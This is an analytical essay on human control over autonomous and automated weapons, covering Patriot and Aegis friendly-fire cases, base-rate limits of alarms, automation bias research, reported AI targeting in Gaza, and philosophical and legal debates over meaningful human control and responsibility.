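US Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This complicates the United States' argument in its 2018 working paper, based on studies of the Patriot accidents, that better training and adherence to established procedures could prevent such mistakes. Following the procedures of the time did not save the Tornado, though better training might have.

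After this accident, the Army kept Patriot launchers on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. Scharre writes that the operator brought the system to "ready" to prepare for an attack. The battery was in automatic mode, so this amounted to an order to fire, which the operator either didn't know or had forgotten. The Patriot missile hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

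Accounts of this second case differ. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Scharre wrote that Army investigators still did not know why the missile had hit the F/A-18, which may have been near the false track. On either account, several people looked at the situation and none corrected the error.

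### Two later cases

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but it had kept its airspace open to airliners.

Iran's accident investigators reported that soldiers had moved the missile unit and failed to realign its radar with north. The bearings it displayed were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be coming from somewhere else. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message didn't get through. He fired without the required permission, and a second missile followed about half a minute later. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence of premeditation but criticised Iran's account as incomplete.

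Simple measures would probably have changed the outcome. The government could have closed the airspace, and the crew could have checked the radar's alignment against a known object. The rule against firing without contact was also good, but it was only an instruction, and the launcher still worked when the operator ignored it.

The US Navy had a similar accident in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an F/A-18 returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman for a Houthi cruise missile and shot it down, according to the Navy investigation described in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both crew members ejected and survived. A missile fired at a second F/A-18 passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

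The cruiser's IFF equipment had failed intermittently, and the people on watch did not know it wasn't working. Its data link was also unreliable. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and its crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The investigators judged the captain's decision wrong given all the information available to him. The Navy said it had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies, and that the IFF problem affected other ships as well.

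In both the Tornado and the Gettysburg cases, the lack of an identification signal from a friendly aircraft looked like evidence of an enemy. A broken transponder, a broken receiver or a hostile missile can each explain a missing signal, so a crew needs to know whether its own equipment works before drawing a conclusion.

### Why rare threats make alarms unreliable

Suppose an air-defence system monitors 10,000 tracks, of which 100 are hostile, and classifies both hostile and friendly tracks correctly 99% of the time. It raises the alarm for 99 hostile tracks and for 1% of the 9,900 friendly ones, which is another 99. Half its alarms are therefore false, even though it classifies 99% of all tracks correctly.

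The weapon in the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles had the same problem when a commander moved it to a district with few military vehicles. An operator who hears that the system is "99% accurate" may still assume that each alarm has a 99% chance of being real.

Hostile tracks were much rarer than 1 in 100 over Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, which it described as a ratio of 4,000 to 1. If a system misclassified 1% of those flights, it would raise about 410 false alarms and nine true ones, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. For only half of its alarms to be false, it could misclassify no more than about one flight in 4,600.

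The actual combination of machines, crews and rules did much better than that, shooting down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. But those two made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements. The number of flights also understates the number of chances for a mistake, because several batteries could observe the same aircraft, perhaps repeatedly. The board said there could have been millions of observations, so an error rate of one in a million would have been enough for an accident or two.

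Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles, clearly intercepting eight and probably the ninth, and the Defense Science Board did not regard it as a failure. The Board criticized the use of a largely automatic procedure, with operators trained to trust the software, because it suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to the IFF system, which exercises had already shown to perform poorly.

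The corridors are a particularly good idea because no one has to make a better decision in the last minute. If a battery treats aircraft in a corridor as friendly unless there is strong evidence otherwise, fewer friendly flights can trigger an alarm. But an enemy might use the corridor too.

### The aircraft that saves its pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is also designed for a rare event, in which a pilot is about to fly into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. The United States cited the system in 2018 as a case for taking control away from a person. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If waiting any longer would bring the path too close to the ground, the computer flies the maneuver.

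Engineers gave the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. It therefore acts very late, when a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have pulled up. In 2016 a student pilot blacked out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled his F-16 out of its dive.

The Air Force began using the system on F-16s in 2014, and it was later added to the F-35. According to public counts from the early 2020s, it had saved about a dozen aircraft and slightly more pilots, since some aircraft carry two people. The totals are probably higher now. The counts are convincing because investigators can work out from the recorded flight path whether an aircraft would have hit the ground.

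Preventing a crash is much easier for a machine than choosing a target, partly because pilots practically always want to avoid crashing. Engineers can also map the ground in advance, and it doesn't move, isn't disguised and can't jam sensors, so a machine can use geometry to calculate whether an aircraft is about to hit it.

The consequences of a false alarm are also very different. The collision system acts late, when the evidence is strong. If it is still wrong, the pilot usually loses a few seconds of control and can then continue the flight, whereas a missile battery's false alarm may kill the people in an aircraft before anybody can correct it. The collision system is good evidence for briefly taking physical control from a person for a purpose that person shares, but it is little evidence about whether software should decide whom to attack.

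### Automation bias

People could filter out a machine's false alarms if they examined each one independently. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes them less likely to do so. Army researchers quoted by Scharre concluded that Patriot operators were nominally in control but had ceded responsibility to the machine. An internal Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

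Psychologists have produced the same behaviour in experiments. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that their gauges were always right. When the aid missed a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two thirds of the time. Related experiments found similar mistakes among professional pilots.

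Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the effect on a much larger scale in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants judged whether aircraft in images were friendly or hostile. Some then received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how thoroughly the adviser had supposedly been tested.

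This design separates automation bias, in which people give up a right answer because the AI contradicts it, from algorithm aversion, in which they keep a wrong answer even though the AI has corrected them.

Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people with the most knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn compared this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge overestimate their competence. Whether participants changed their answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, their self-confidence and the amount of testing behind the advice.

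The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The study therefore can't predict how often a trained crew will accept a false alarm. But it does suggest that a short introductory course could make operators worse at checking an AI system, by teaching them enough to trust it but not enough to recognise when it fails. Patriot crews had much more training than that, but it concentrated on recognising threats and gave little attention to false alarms.

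### Short reviews in Gaza and AI in the Iran conflict

This problem is worst when human review is little more than a formality. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, an Israeli military system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The investigation relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the system had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

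A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each name could check 180 names in an hour. If 10% of the names are wrong, 18 of them should not be on the list. Checking the person's sex would catch only the women listed by mistake. A male civilian who shares a militant's name, or who now uses his old phone, would pass the check.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the legal definition. The officers' descriptions are detailed and broadly consistent, but outsiders have no logs to check them or the military's denial against.

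Logs matter because memories and early official statements can both be badly wrong. After the Vincennes accident, Admiral Crowe announced that the airliner had been diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the inquiry found it had been climbing inside the corridor. Several crew members sincerely remembered the lower altitude, and only the tapes and evidence from other sources settled the matter. The equivalent for a targeting database would be a record of when each reviewer opened a file, what they looked at, and how often they said no.

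The public evidence about AI-assisted targeting in Iran in 2026 is thinner. Fox News reported that the US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict, but this does not establish that software proposed any particular target or caused any particular mistake. American officials say that people make the final decisions about targets. That leaves open the important question of how carefully people review each target, since someone who approves one after 20 seconds has still made the final decision.

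### When a human check helps

A human check can remove false alarms, but it can also reject real threats. It reduces total harm if

*A* × *s* × *F* > *T* × *m* × *M*

Here *A* is the number of false alarms, *s* is the share of them that the person rejects, and *F* is the harm from one wrongful attack. *T* is the number of true alarms, *m* is the share of them that the person wrongly rejects or takes too long to approve, and *M* is the harm from letting one real threat through.

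Suppose a system correctly classifies 99% of threatening tracks and 99% of harmless ones, and its operator rejects 60% of false alarms but misses 10% of real threats. These percentages are invented, but they show how much depends on the surroundings.

| Situation | False alarms | True alarms | Wrongful attacks prevented | Real threats let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy attack: 100 friendly and 100 hostile tracks | 1 | 99 | 0.6 | 9.9 |
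| 9,900 friendly and 100 hostile tracks | 99 | 99 | 59 | 9.9 |
| Iraq in 2003: 41,000 friendly flights and 9 missiles | 410 | 8.9 | 246 | 0.9 |

In the heavy attack, the operator lets through about 16 real threats for each wrongful attack prevented, so the operator's check does harm unless a wrongful attack is more than 16 times as bad as a missed threat. In the Iraqi case, the check is worthwhile unless a missed missile is more than about 275 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. A missile carrying a chemical warhead towards a crowded base could be that bad, but the threshold is high. Automatic fire can therefore be justified during a mass attack and human approval on an ordinary night, even with the same machine and operator.

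Automation bias reduces *s*. If the operator rejects only 5% of false alarms in the middle row, the check prevents about five wrongful attacks, but the same delays still let through about ten real threats. More time won't raise *s* much unless the operator also has independent evidence, such as the flight schedule.

In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre when a new computer system reported five American nuclear missiles on their way. According to Scharre, Petrov reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the false alarm. Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack. But his reasoning was sound because it drew on how an enemy would be likely to start a war, which the sensors could not measure.

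The formula applies only when a person reviews alarms raised by a machine. On the Vincennes, people proposed the attack, and a machine check on them might have been more useful. If the recorded data contradicted the stated reason for the attack, the firing key could have required confirmation of a warning such as "Reported descending; radar shows climbing." Reading it would take a second or two, probably a worthwhile delay in the captain's last minute. However, a crew that sees too many such warnings will learn to dismiss them.

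An army can estimate *s* and *m* in exercises by mixing known false alarms with realistic threats, without telling the operators which are which. It should use the same workload and time limits as in war, and repeat the exercise after software updates. If operators reject false alarms no more often than real threats, the army could get the same result by discarding alarms at random.

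## Whether control exercised in advance counts as human control

If a last-second check on a machine achieves little, an army has to rely on what people decided earlier. Critics reply that a decision made hours or months before an attack isn't control of that attack. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for such a decision to count as control, which they called tracking and tracing.

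### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from theories of free will. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza held that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobe may see someone in trouble outside and know that he should help, but be unable to leave the house. His fear doesn't respond to the reason, so he isn't to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a weapon, its operators and their displays together as one way of deciding.

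Tracking requires this whole system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what someone would believe if the facts were different. For example, the system tracks the reason to spare children if it would hold fire when children are present and attack when none are. A strike that harms no child doesn't prove this, since the children may have been elsewhere. No system passes such a test every time, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accepted that people may have to set a reliability threshold for each purpose.

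Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. The usual example is a drunk driver. He is too drunk to drive safely by the time he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink, knowing that he would drive.

The same example shows why tracing is not enough. The driver is to blame for the crash, but he did not have the car under control. Tracing identifies a person to hold responsible, but control also requires tracking, which means that someone's reasons governed what happened.

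### Cars with two drivers

Neither condition requires physical control. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio explored the tracking condition with "dual-mode" cars, such as Teslas with Autopilot, which a person and software take turns driving. The reasons a car responds to can be close to the action (brake now) or distant from it (drive cautiously near schools). If an exhausted driver wants to get home without hurting anyone, software that slows down near every school may serve that wish better than his own driving.

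The distant reasons can come from people other than the driver. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accepted that a system can be under meaningful control if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of designers, programmers or legislators, even if it sometimes ignores its operator. They also accepted that a system under meaningful control can pursue bad goals.

A person at the wheel can also have very little control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues described a car that can drive itself for a whole trip but requires its driver to stay alert and take over on request. The manufacturer advertises the car's autonomy, and the car doesn't monitor whether the driver is paying attention. If an alarm then gives a drowsy driver two seconds to act, it seems unfair to hold him responsible for the result. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed that people's responsibility should match their ability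 and authority to control the system. The same principle would protect a weapon's operator from blame for a decision he had no real chance to change.

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that tracking conflicts with theories on which reasons are "agent-neutral", including many versions of consequentialism. On these theories, everyone has the same reason to prevent a death, so we can't identify who is responsible by asking whose reasons a weapon followed. Engineers can still test whether the weapon holds fire near children, so the conflict matters more when tracking is used to assign blame than when it is used as a design requirement.

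### A radar beside a hospital

Suppose a crew launches a weapon like the Harpy to spend two hours searching for an air-defence radar. An hour later, the enemy drives the radar into a hospital car park and switches it on. The radar is still a military objective, but an attack is now lawful only if the expected harm to patients and staff is not excessive. The weapon therefore needs to respond to that harm as well as to the radar.

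| Stage | Tracking: does the system respond to the hospital? | Tracing: does someone understand the risk and their responsibility for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | No, if the only sensor picks up radar signals | Yes, if the engineers know that the weapon can't detect buildings and accept responsibility for that |
| Testing and approval | Still no, though tests can expose the problem | Yes, if officials approve the weapon knowing this |
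| Deployment | Yes for hospitals on the staff's map, if the weapon must keep away from them | Yes, if the commander knows what the weapon and the map will miss |
| Use | Yes, if a supervisor sees the hospital in time and can abort | Yes, if the crew knows that the radar may move |
| Review | Too late for this attack | Investigators can find out who understood what |

A map of forbidden zones can make a weapon respond to hospitals it can't detect, because the system includes the people who drew the map. But if the map shows only 18 of an area's 20 medical sites, the weapon will spare a radar beside any of those 18 and attack one beside either of the other two. An enemy who wants to protect the radar will put it beside a well-known hospital, while one who wants to provoke an atrocity will look for a new field hospital. The zones also protect a radar beside a hospital that everyone left a week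 ago.

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) compared control over a weapon to archery. A skilled archer can't touch the arrow after releasing it, but controls the shot beforehand by sensing the wind and waiting for a lull. The longer the flight, the more can change before the arrow lands. For most of history, people have regarded harm from such a change as terrible but not immoral, provided the archer did as well as ability and knowledge allowed. Devitt then imagined a projectile that could abort when a child walked into the target building, and thought preventing the harm seemed just.

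Her example suggests that bad luck becomes a weaker excuse as technology improves. Once engineers can cheaply add a camera that recognises hospitals, or a receiver for abort orders, somebody has to justify leaving it out.

Tracing can fail even when everybody is competent. The engineers may know the weapon can't detect buildings, but not that an army will use it near a city. The commander may know the city but think a "discriminating" weapon recognises hospitals. Between them they have the necessary knowledge, but tracing requires one person to have that understanding, and neither does.

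### Joining design to planning

The philosopher Steven Umbrello proposed a way to make this kind of split less likely. He combined tracking and tracing with Ekelhof's description of how armed forces plan air strikes. Planners decide on the target, the area and the acceptable harm, and designers determine whether the weapon can respond to those decisions. Planners may choose the wrong weapon for a mission if they don't understand its design, and designers who don't understand the planning may build a weapon that doesn't respond to what commanders care about. Umbrello therefore wanted planners to join the design teams.

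He concluded that even "full" autonomy, with no supervision during an attack, need not be a problem if the weapon meets strict conditions at both levels. More autonomy might increase meaningful control. On his account, a civilian death doesn't prove that people lost control, because planners may have foreseen the harm and lawfully accepted it. If the weapon kills more civilians than the planners allowed, investigators should ask whether its designers made it responsive enough to the planners' intentions.

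This works well for a fixed compound. Umbrello admitted that attacks that develop during a mission are harder, especially for weapons on the ground, and that planning may not be enough for them. He would then rely on designing the weapon to respond to as many of the commander's reasons as possible. In the hospital case, that means a better sensor or a supervisor. With closer cooperation, the commander would have learned what the weapon couldn't detect, but nobody in the planning room knew where the enemy was about to drive.

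### General rules and particular attacks

The philosopher Peter Asaro rejects the idea that planning can replace a decision about each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that he and the legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell insist that a human operator take a "near-time decision" to start each one. Devitt also cites Asaro and the roboticist Noel Sharkey as arguing that autonomous weapons can't track the reasoning the law requires or adapt when morally relevant facts change.

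Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, similarly wanted a person to "decide afresh" each time. The ICRC said that someone who activates a weapon without knowing which target it will hit has arguably not applied any intention to the specific attack that follows.

The legal scholar Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replied that the same is true of weapons and tactics that armed forces have long used. A helicopter crew that detects a submarine by sonar can drop a Mark 46 torpedo, which seeks out any submarine within its range. The CAPTOR mine selected its own target. Soldiers fire at suspected positions to make the enemy reveal themselves, and use barrages to cover an area without aiming at a specific target.

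These comparisons are good evidence against requiring a decision about a specific target every time. They are less convincing about delay, because the helicopter crew has just heard a submarine, and a shell usually lands soon after someone orders the shot. CAPTOR is a closer match because it could wait for a long time, but it waited in deep water, where there are no hospitals. Heller wrote that such weapons and tactics had long been in use without ethical objection, which is not true of mines in general. Most states have joined a 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, largely because those mines go on killing civilians after the fighting ends.

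A general rule can still be a judgement about a later attack if its author considered the feature that turns out to matter. A commander who forbids attacks within 500 metres of any hospital has judged the case of the radar in the hospital car park, even without knowing which hospital the enemy would choose. A commander who never thought about hospitals hasn't judged that case, but neither would an operator making Asaro's near-time decision who saw only a radar signal on the screen. The objection is therefore right that somebody must have judged the relevant facts, but deciding close to the time of the attack is only one way to learn them.

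### Who answers for a mistake

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that using autonomous weapons with sophisticated AI is unethical unless someone can be held responsible for what the weapons do. Critics fear a "responsibility gap" because the many programmers, testers, lawyers, buyers and commanders involved can each blame the others, and because the weapon may do something that none of them foresaw.

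In its 2018 paper, the United States replied that machines "are not intervening moral agents". If a soldier ignores orders and shoots a prisoner, his own choice comes between his commander's decision and the death. A missile makes no such choice, so the people who used it can't pass the blame to it. This reply rules out the excuse that "the machine decided", but it doesn't show which person is to blame, or that anyone is.

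The answer also depends on the kind of responsibility. Moral responsibility is about whether it is fair to blame someone, and carelessness can be enough. Criminal liability for a war crime requires a court to find that the person acted with a guilty state of mind, normally intent or knowledge and sometimes recklessness. State responsibility means that a country must answer for its forces' breaches of international law, for instance by paying compensation, even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

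Suppose the weapon attacks the radar and kills far more patients than the military advantage could justify.

| What people knew | Moral responsibility | Criminal liability | State responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander expected clearly excessive deaths and launched anyway | The commander | The commander | Yes |
| A programmer knew that the weapon ignored the forbidden zones, and hid it | The programmer | Possibly the programmer | Probably |
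| The staff carelessly used last year's map | The staff, and perhaps the commander | Usually nobody, for a war crime | Probably, for failing to take precautions |
| Nobody could reasonably have known | Nobody | Nobody | Doubtful |

#### Direct criminal responsibility

Heller's argument about direct responsibility mainly concerns the top two rows. Involving many people creates a responsibility gap only if it prevents a court from convicting any of them. If someone deliberately programs or orders a war crime, the weapon's system will probably hold a trace of it. Involving more people also makes it more likely that at least one of them knew of the danger.

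Heller gives the example of a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of police. The officer who activated the weapon didn't know it could make this mistake, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. This may be harder than he suggests, because aiding a crime normally requires that somebody else committed one, and the officer didn't. Prosecutors might have to argue instead that the programmer committed the crime by using the officer as an unwitting instrument.

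Heller concedes that there is an accountability gap for mistakes that nobody foresaw, but he argues that human soldiers leave the same gap. A court can't convict a bombardier of a war crime if an unexpected wind carries his bombs into a town, nor can it convict a soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank. Someone who doesn't realise that a building is a hospital lacks the state of mind required for the crime of attacking it, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. The gap would therefore be an argument against autonomous weapons only if they made such mistakes more often than people do. An operator would also find it hard to plead ignorance after the weapon had gone wrong once.

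This is persuasive about convictions but less so about moral blame. A soldier who carelessly fires at an ambulance is to blame even if no court can convict him of a war crime. A weapon can make the same mistake after everyone involved has taken reasonable care, leaving no careless person to blame.

Tracing narrows this moral gap but doesn't remove it. If tests predict one wrongful attack in every 1,000 missions, an officer who orders 1,000 missions has knowingly accepted about one such attack. The officer has to justify taking that risk, even though nobody could have predicted which mission would go wrong.

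#### Command and state responsibility

A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by people under his effective control. Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons would leave a gap in this doctrine too. Heller agrees that the doctrine doesn't apply to a machine, which can't commit a crime, but argues that it does apply to the human subordinates who program and use it. A military commander is liable if he knew or should have known about their crimes. A civilian superior, such as a manager at an arms company, is liable only if he knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them.

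In the Naser Orić case, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that prosecutors don't have to identify the individual perpetrators, as long as they establish that the perpetrators belonged to a group under the superior's control. If someone in a software team deliberately disabled a weapon's forbidden zones so that it would hit hospitals, the head of the team could be liable even if nobody could identify the programmer. Heller concludes that the only gap peculiar to autonomous weapons arises when a guilty person can't be identified and belongs to a group outside any chain of command.

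Command responsibility thus closes much of the gap in responsibility that arises when many people are involved, but only if one of them committed a crime. If the staff merely used an old map, the commander had no crime to prevent or punish.

State responsibility can cover some of those cases because it doesn't depend on convicting anybody. In 1996, the United States settled Iran's case over Flight 655 without admitting legal liability. It agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, although its own inquiry had found no culpable conduct by the crew. But a state legally owes compensation only if it has broken a rule, so an unforeseeable error might leave victims' families with no legal claim. Compensation also doesn't meet Sparrow's demand if he wants a particular person to answer for the deaths.

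### Dignity

Some critics would object even if the weapon were accurate and a commander accepted full responsibility. Heyns argued that a machine, "bloodless and without morality or mortality", can't do justice to the gravity of a decision to use force. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued that such a weapon reduces its victim to a "data point". Sparrow based his objection on the respect soldiers owe to the humanity of their enemies.

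Heller answered that a weapon carries out targeting rules that people wrote, so it doesn't decide to kill anyone. He also thought the objection would condemn much of modern warfare. The crew of a B-52 at 25,000 feet knows no more about the people below than the commander who launches an autonomous weapon, and the victims can't tell whether a person or a machine aimed the bomb. Some might prefer a machine, which feels no hatred and may kill more cleanly.

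The comparison with bombers shows that the objection applies more widely than its supporters usually suggest, but does not refute it. Someone who thinks it is degrading to die as a data point can say the same about high-altitude bombing. Heller accepts that no argument can refute a person who thinks killing by machine is wrong whatever its consequences. Sparrow, who is less absolute, allows that the relationship that matters may be between the officer who authorises the launch and the people that officer intends to kill, and that a large reduction in civilian deaths would be a strong argument for using the weapons.

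Like the argument for leaving room for mercy, the objection is strongest against weapons that recognise and attack people. The replies about responsibility don't answer it, because the victims would still have been reduced to data points even if a court convicted a commander for every unlawful death.

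## Military necessity, operating environment and the amount of control required

Critics who object to killing by machine on grounds of dignity want a person to decide on every attack on people, wherever it happens. Most governments and many scholars would let the amount of control vary with the weapon and its surroundings. They disagree about who may declare that less control is enough and what that person must show first.

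### Three ways to set the amount of control

The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", has no fixed minimum. According to the 2018 US working paper, what is appropriate can depend on five things, so an official assessing a weapon has five questions to answer:

- What weapon is it?
- In which domain (land, sea or air, for example) will troops use it?
- What type of warfare is it for?
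- What is the operational context?
- Which of the weapon's functions is the official considering?

The last question is particularly useful because different functions of one weapon can need different amounts of control. A computer should aim Phalanx, for instance, but the captain should decide when to switch on its automatic mode.

Two officials could give the same five answers about a drone that searches for and attacks lorries and still disagree about whether someone must approve each strike. The government that wants the drone settles the disagreement, usually in private.

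In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini put the burden of proof on that government. They agreed that no single level of control suits every weapon. But because nobody can fully predict how autonomous weapons will behave, they would apply the strictest control unless an exception covers the case. Under the strictest control, a person studies the target and starts each attack. Under looser forms, a person approves the software's choice, or can only veto it within a short time.

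Under this rule, a government can't grant itself an exception. States must agree internationally on a list of exceptions, which might include guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship. Each exception must preserve three human roles. People must be able to keep a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack, someone must be answerable for the attack, and decisions that affect people's lives and property must remain with moral agents, which machines are not.

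This prevents a government from deciding that its own new weapon is safe enough, but it also gives other governments power over that weapon. A rival could refuse an exception that would save a ship's crew. Agreement can also take a long time, since states needed 12 years of talks to settle even a non-binding characterisation of these weapons. A government could avoid both problems by adopting the default on its own and publishing its exceptions with its reasons for them. That would be weaker than an international list, but outsiders could see what the government had exempted.

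The 2020 report by SIPRI and the ICRC is more practical. It sets out measures on the weapon, the environment and supervision that planners can combine, instead of ranking weapons on one scale of control. The environmental measures get the least attention in public debate. An army can restrict a weapon to areas without civilians, or keep civilians out with fences, patrols and warnings while the weapon is active. A base commander who has fenced off two kilometres of empty ground can reasonably supervise an automatic gun less closely than one whose fence runs beside a market.

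One kind of measure can therefore make up for a lack of another, but only if it deals with the same danger. A smaller search area reduces the number of buses that a weapon might mistake for launchers, but it doesn't help the weapon recognise that a soldier inside the area is surrendering.

### What necessity can justify

An army that wants less human supervision of its weapons usually appeals to military necessity, claiming that the enemy is too fast for human approval or has jammed the control link. Either claim may be true, but the law limits what military necessity can justify.

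In the 1948 trial of German generals known as the Hostage case, a US military tribunal at Nuremberg held that "military necessity or expediency do not justify a violation of positive rules". But it accepted a plea of necessity from one general, Lothar Rendulic, whose troops had destroyed most of the buildings in Finnmark, in northern Norway, as they retreated in 1944. The rule on enemy property itself allows destruction that the necessities of war imperatively demand, and the tribunal found that Rendulic had honestly believed Soviet forces were about to pursue him, although they were not.

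The bans on attacking civilians and on indiscriminate attacks have no such exception. A commander can't argue that a weapon had to ignore the difference between soldiers and civilians because checking would have taken too long.

Military necessity matters to the rule on precautions. Attackers must take *feasible* precautions, meaning those that are practically possible in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military needs. If heavy jamming makes live supervision impossible, the law doesn't require it. But the commander must still take the other precautions that remain feasible and have good grounds to expect the attack to be lawful. For example, if the staff would normally rely on a supervisor to notice civilian traffic but can't have one, they must change the plan. They can choose a road without civilian traffic, use a different weapon, or call off the mission.

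It is also hard to say what is "feasible" when maintaining control endangers the controllers. Controllers in a vehicle close to the front might be able to keep a jam-resistant link working, but at greater risk to themselves. The law doesn't specify how to weigh their lives against those of civilians on the road. It seems reasonable to expect soldiers to accept some additional danger to spare civilians, but lawyers disagree about how much.

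### When armies create the need for speed

Critics of the argument from speed say that armies are causing the time pressure they cite. One side automates to react faster, the other automates in response, and soon both claim that human approval is too slow.

Suppose two rival states each choose between requiring human approval and firing automatically. The numbers are invented scores for one state's security, where higher is better.

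| | Rival requires approval | Rival fires automatically |
|---|---|---|
| This state requires approval | 3 | 1 |
| This state fires automatically | 4 | 2 |

Automating gains this state one point whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both automate and score 2 each, when they would have scored 3 each by keeping human approval. Each government is right that waiting for a person would leave it worse off, but the critics are also right that the governments' own choices created this pressure.

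An agreement could keep both at 3, but only if each side could detect cheating. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell whether a missile needs a person's approval, because a software change might remove that requirement overnight. States may find it easier to agree on things that outsiders can observe, such as what kind of target a weapon attacks.

The objection is weaker for a crew already under attack. Sailors with 24 seconds to stop a missile didn't choose its speed, and it would be perverse to let them die because their government helped start an arms race. When the government plans its next weapon, however, it can buy a radar that detects missiles further away, which gives people more time, and it should count a rival's likely reaction as a reason not to automate.

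The case for speed is also weaker for attackers than for defenders, since attackers usually choose when to start. Suppose a rocket launcher fires and will be under cover in five minutes, and a drone needs three minutes to reach it. An operator who takes 90 seconds to approve the attack after the drone arrives leaves 30 seconds to carry it out. If the launcher would be under cover in four minutes, that approval would take too long, but the army could start the assessment while the drone was on its way.

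### Four cases

The same four questions help to decide how much control a particular weapon needs: whether supervision would work, who else may be present, whether conditions match those in the tests, and how the weapon stops. In the comparison below, the radar-seeking weapon resembles a Harpy with a timer and no receiver, and the drone searches ten kilometres of road for tanks without requesting approval.

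| Question | Ship's gun on the open sea | Radar-seeking weapon over desert | Drone hunting tanks under jamming | Weapon that attacks people in a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would supervision work? | Mainly before an attack, by switching the automatic mode on or off | No, because nobody can contact the weapon | Not while the jamming lasts | Possibly, if someone examines each person before the weapon fires |
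| Who else may be present? | Friendly ships and aircraft, few civilians | Very few people apart from the radar's crew | Medics, and residents who stayed behind | Residents, medics, and wounded or surrendering soldiers |
| Do conditions match the tests? | Usually, for known types of missile | Probably, if the enemy's radars are known | Doubtful, after weeks of mud, damage and new camouflage | Hardly, because people behave in too many ways |
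| How does it stop? | The crew switches it off | Its timer runs out | Its permission lapses without contact, or a timer runs out | Someone aborts, too late for the person it has just shot |

**The ship's gun** needs the least supervision during an attack, because a human check would use up most of the available time and the sea around the ship is mostly empty. It is an easy case under the American standard and would be an obvious candidate for Amoroso and Tamburrini's list of exceptions.

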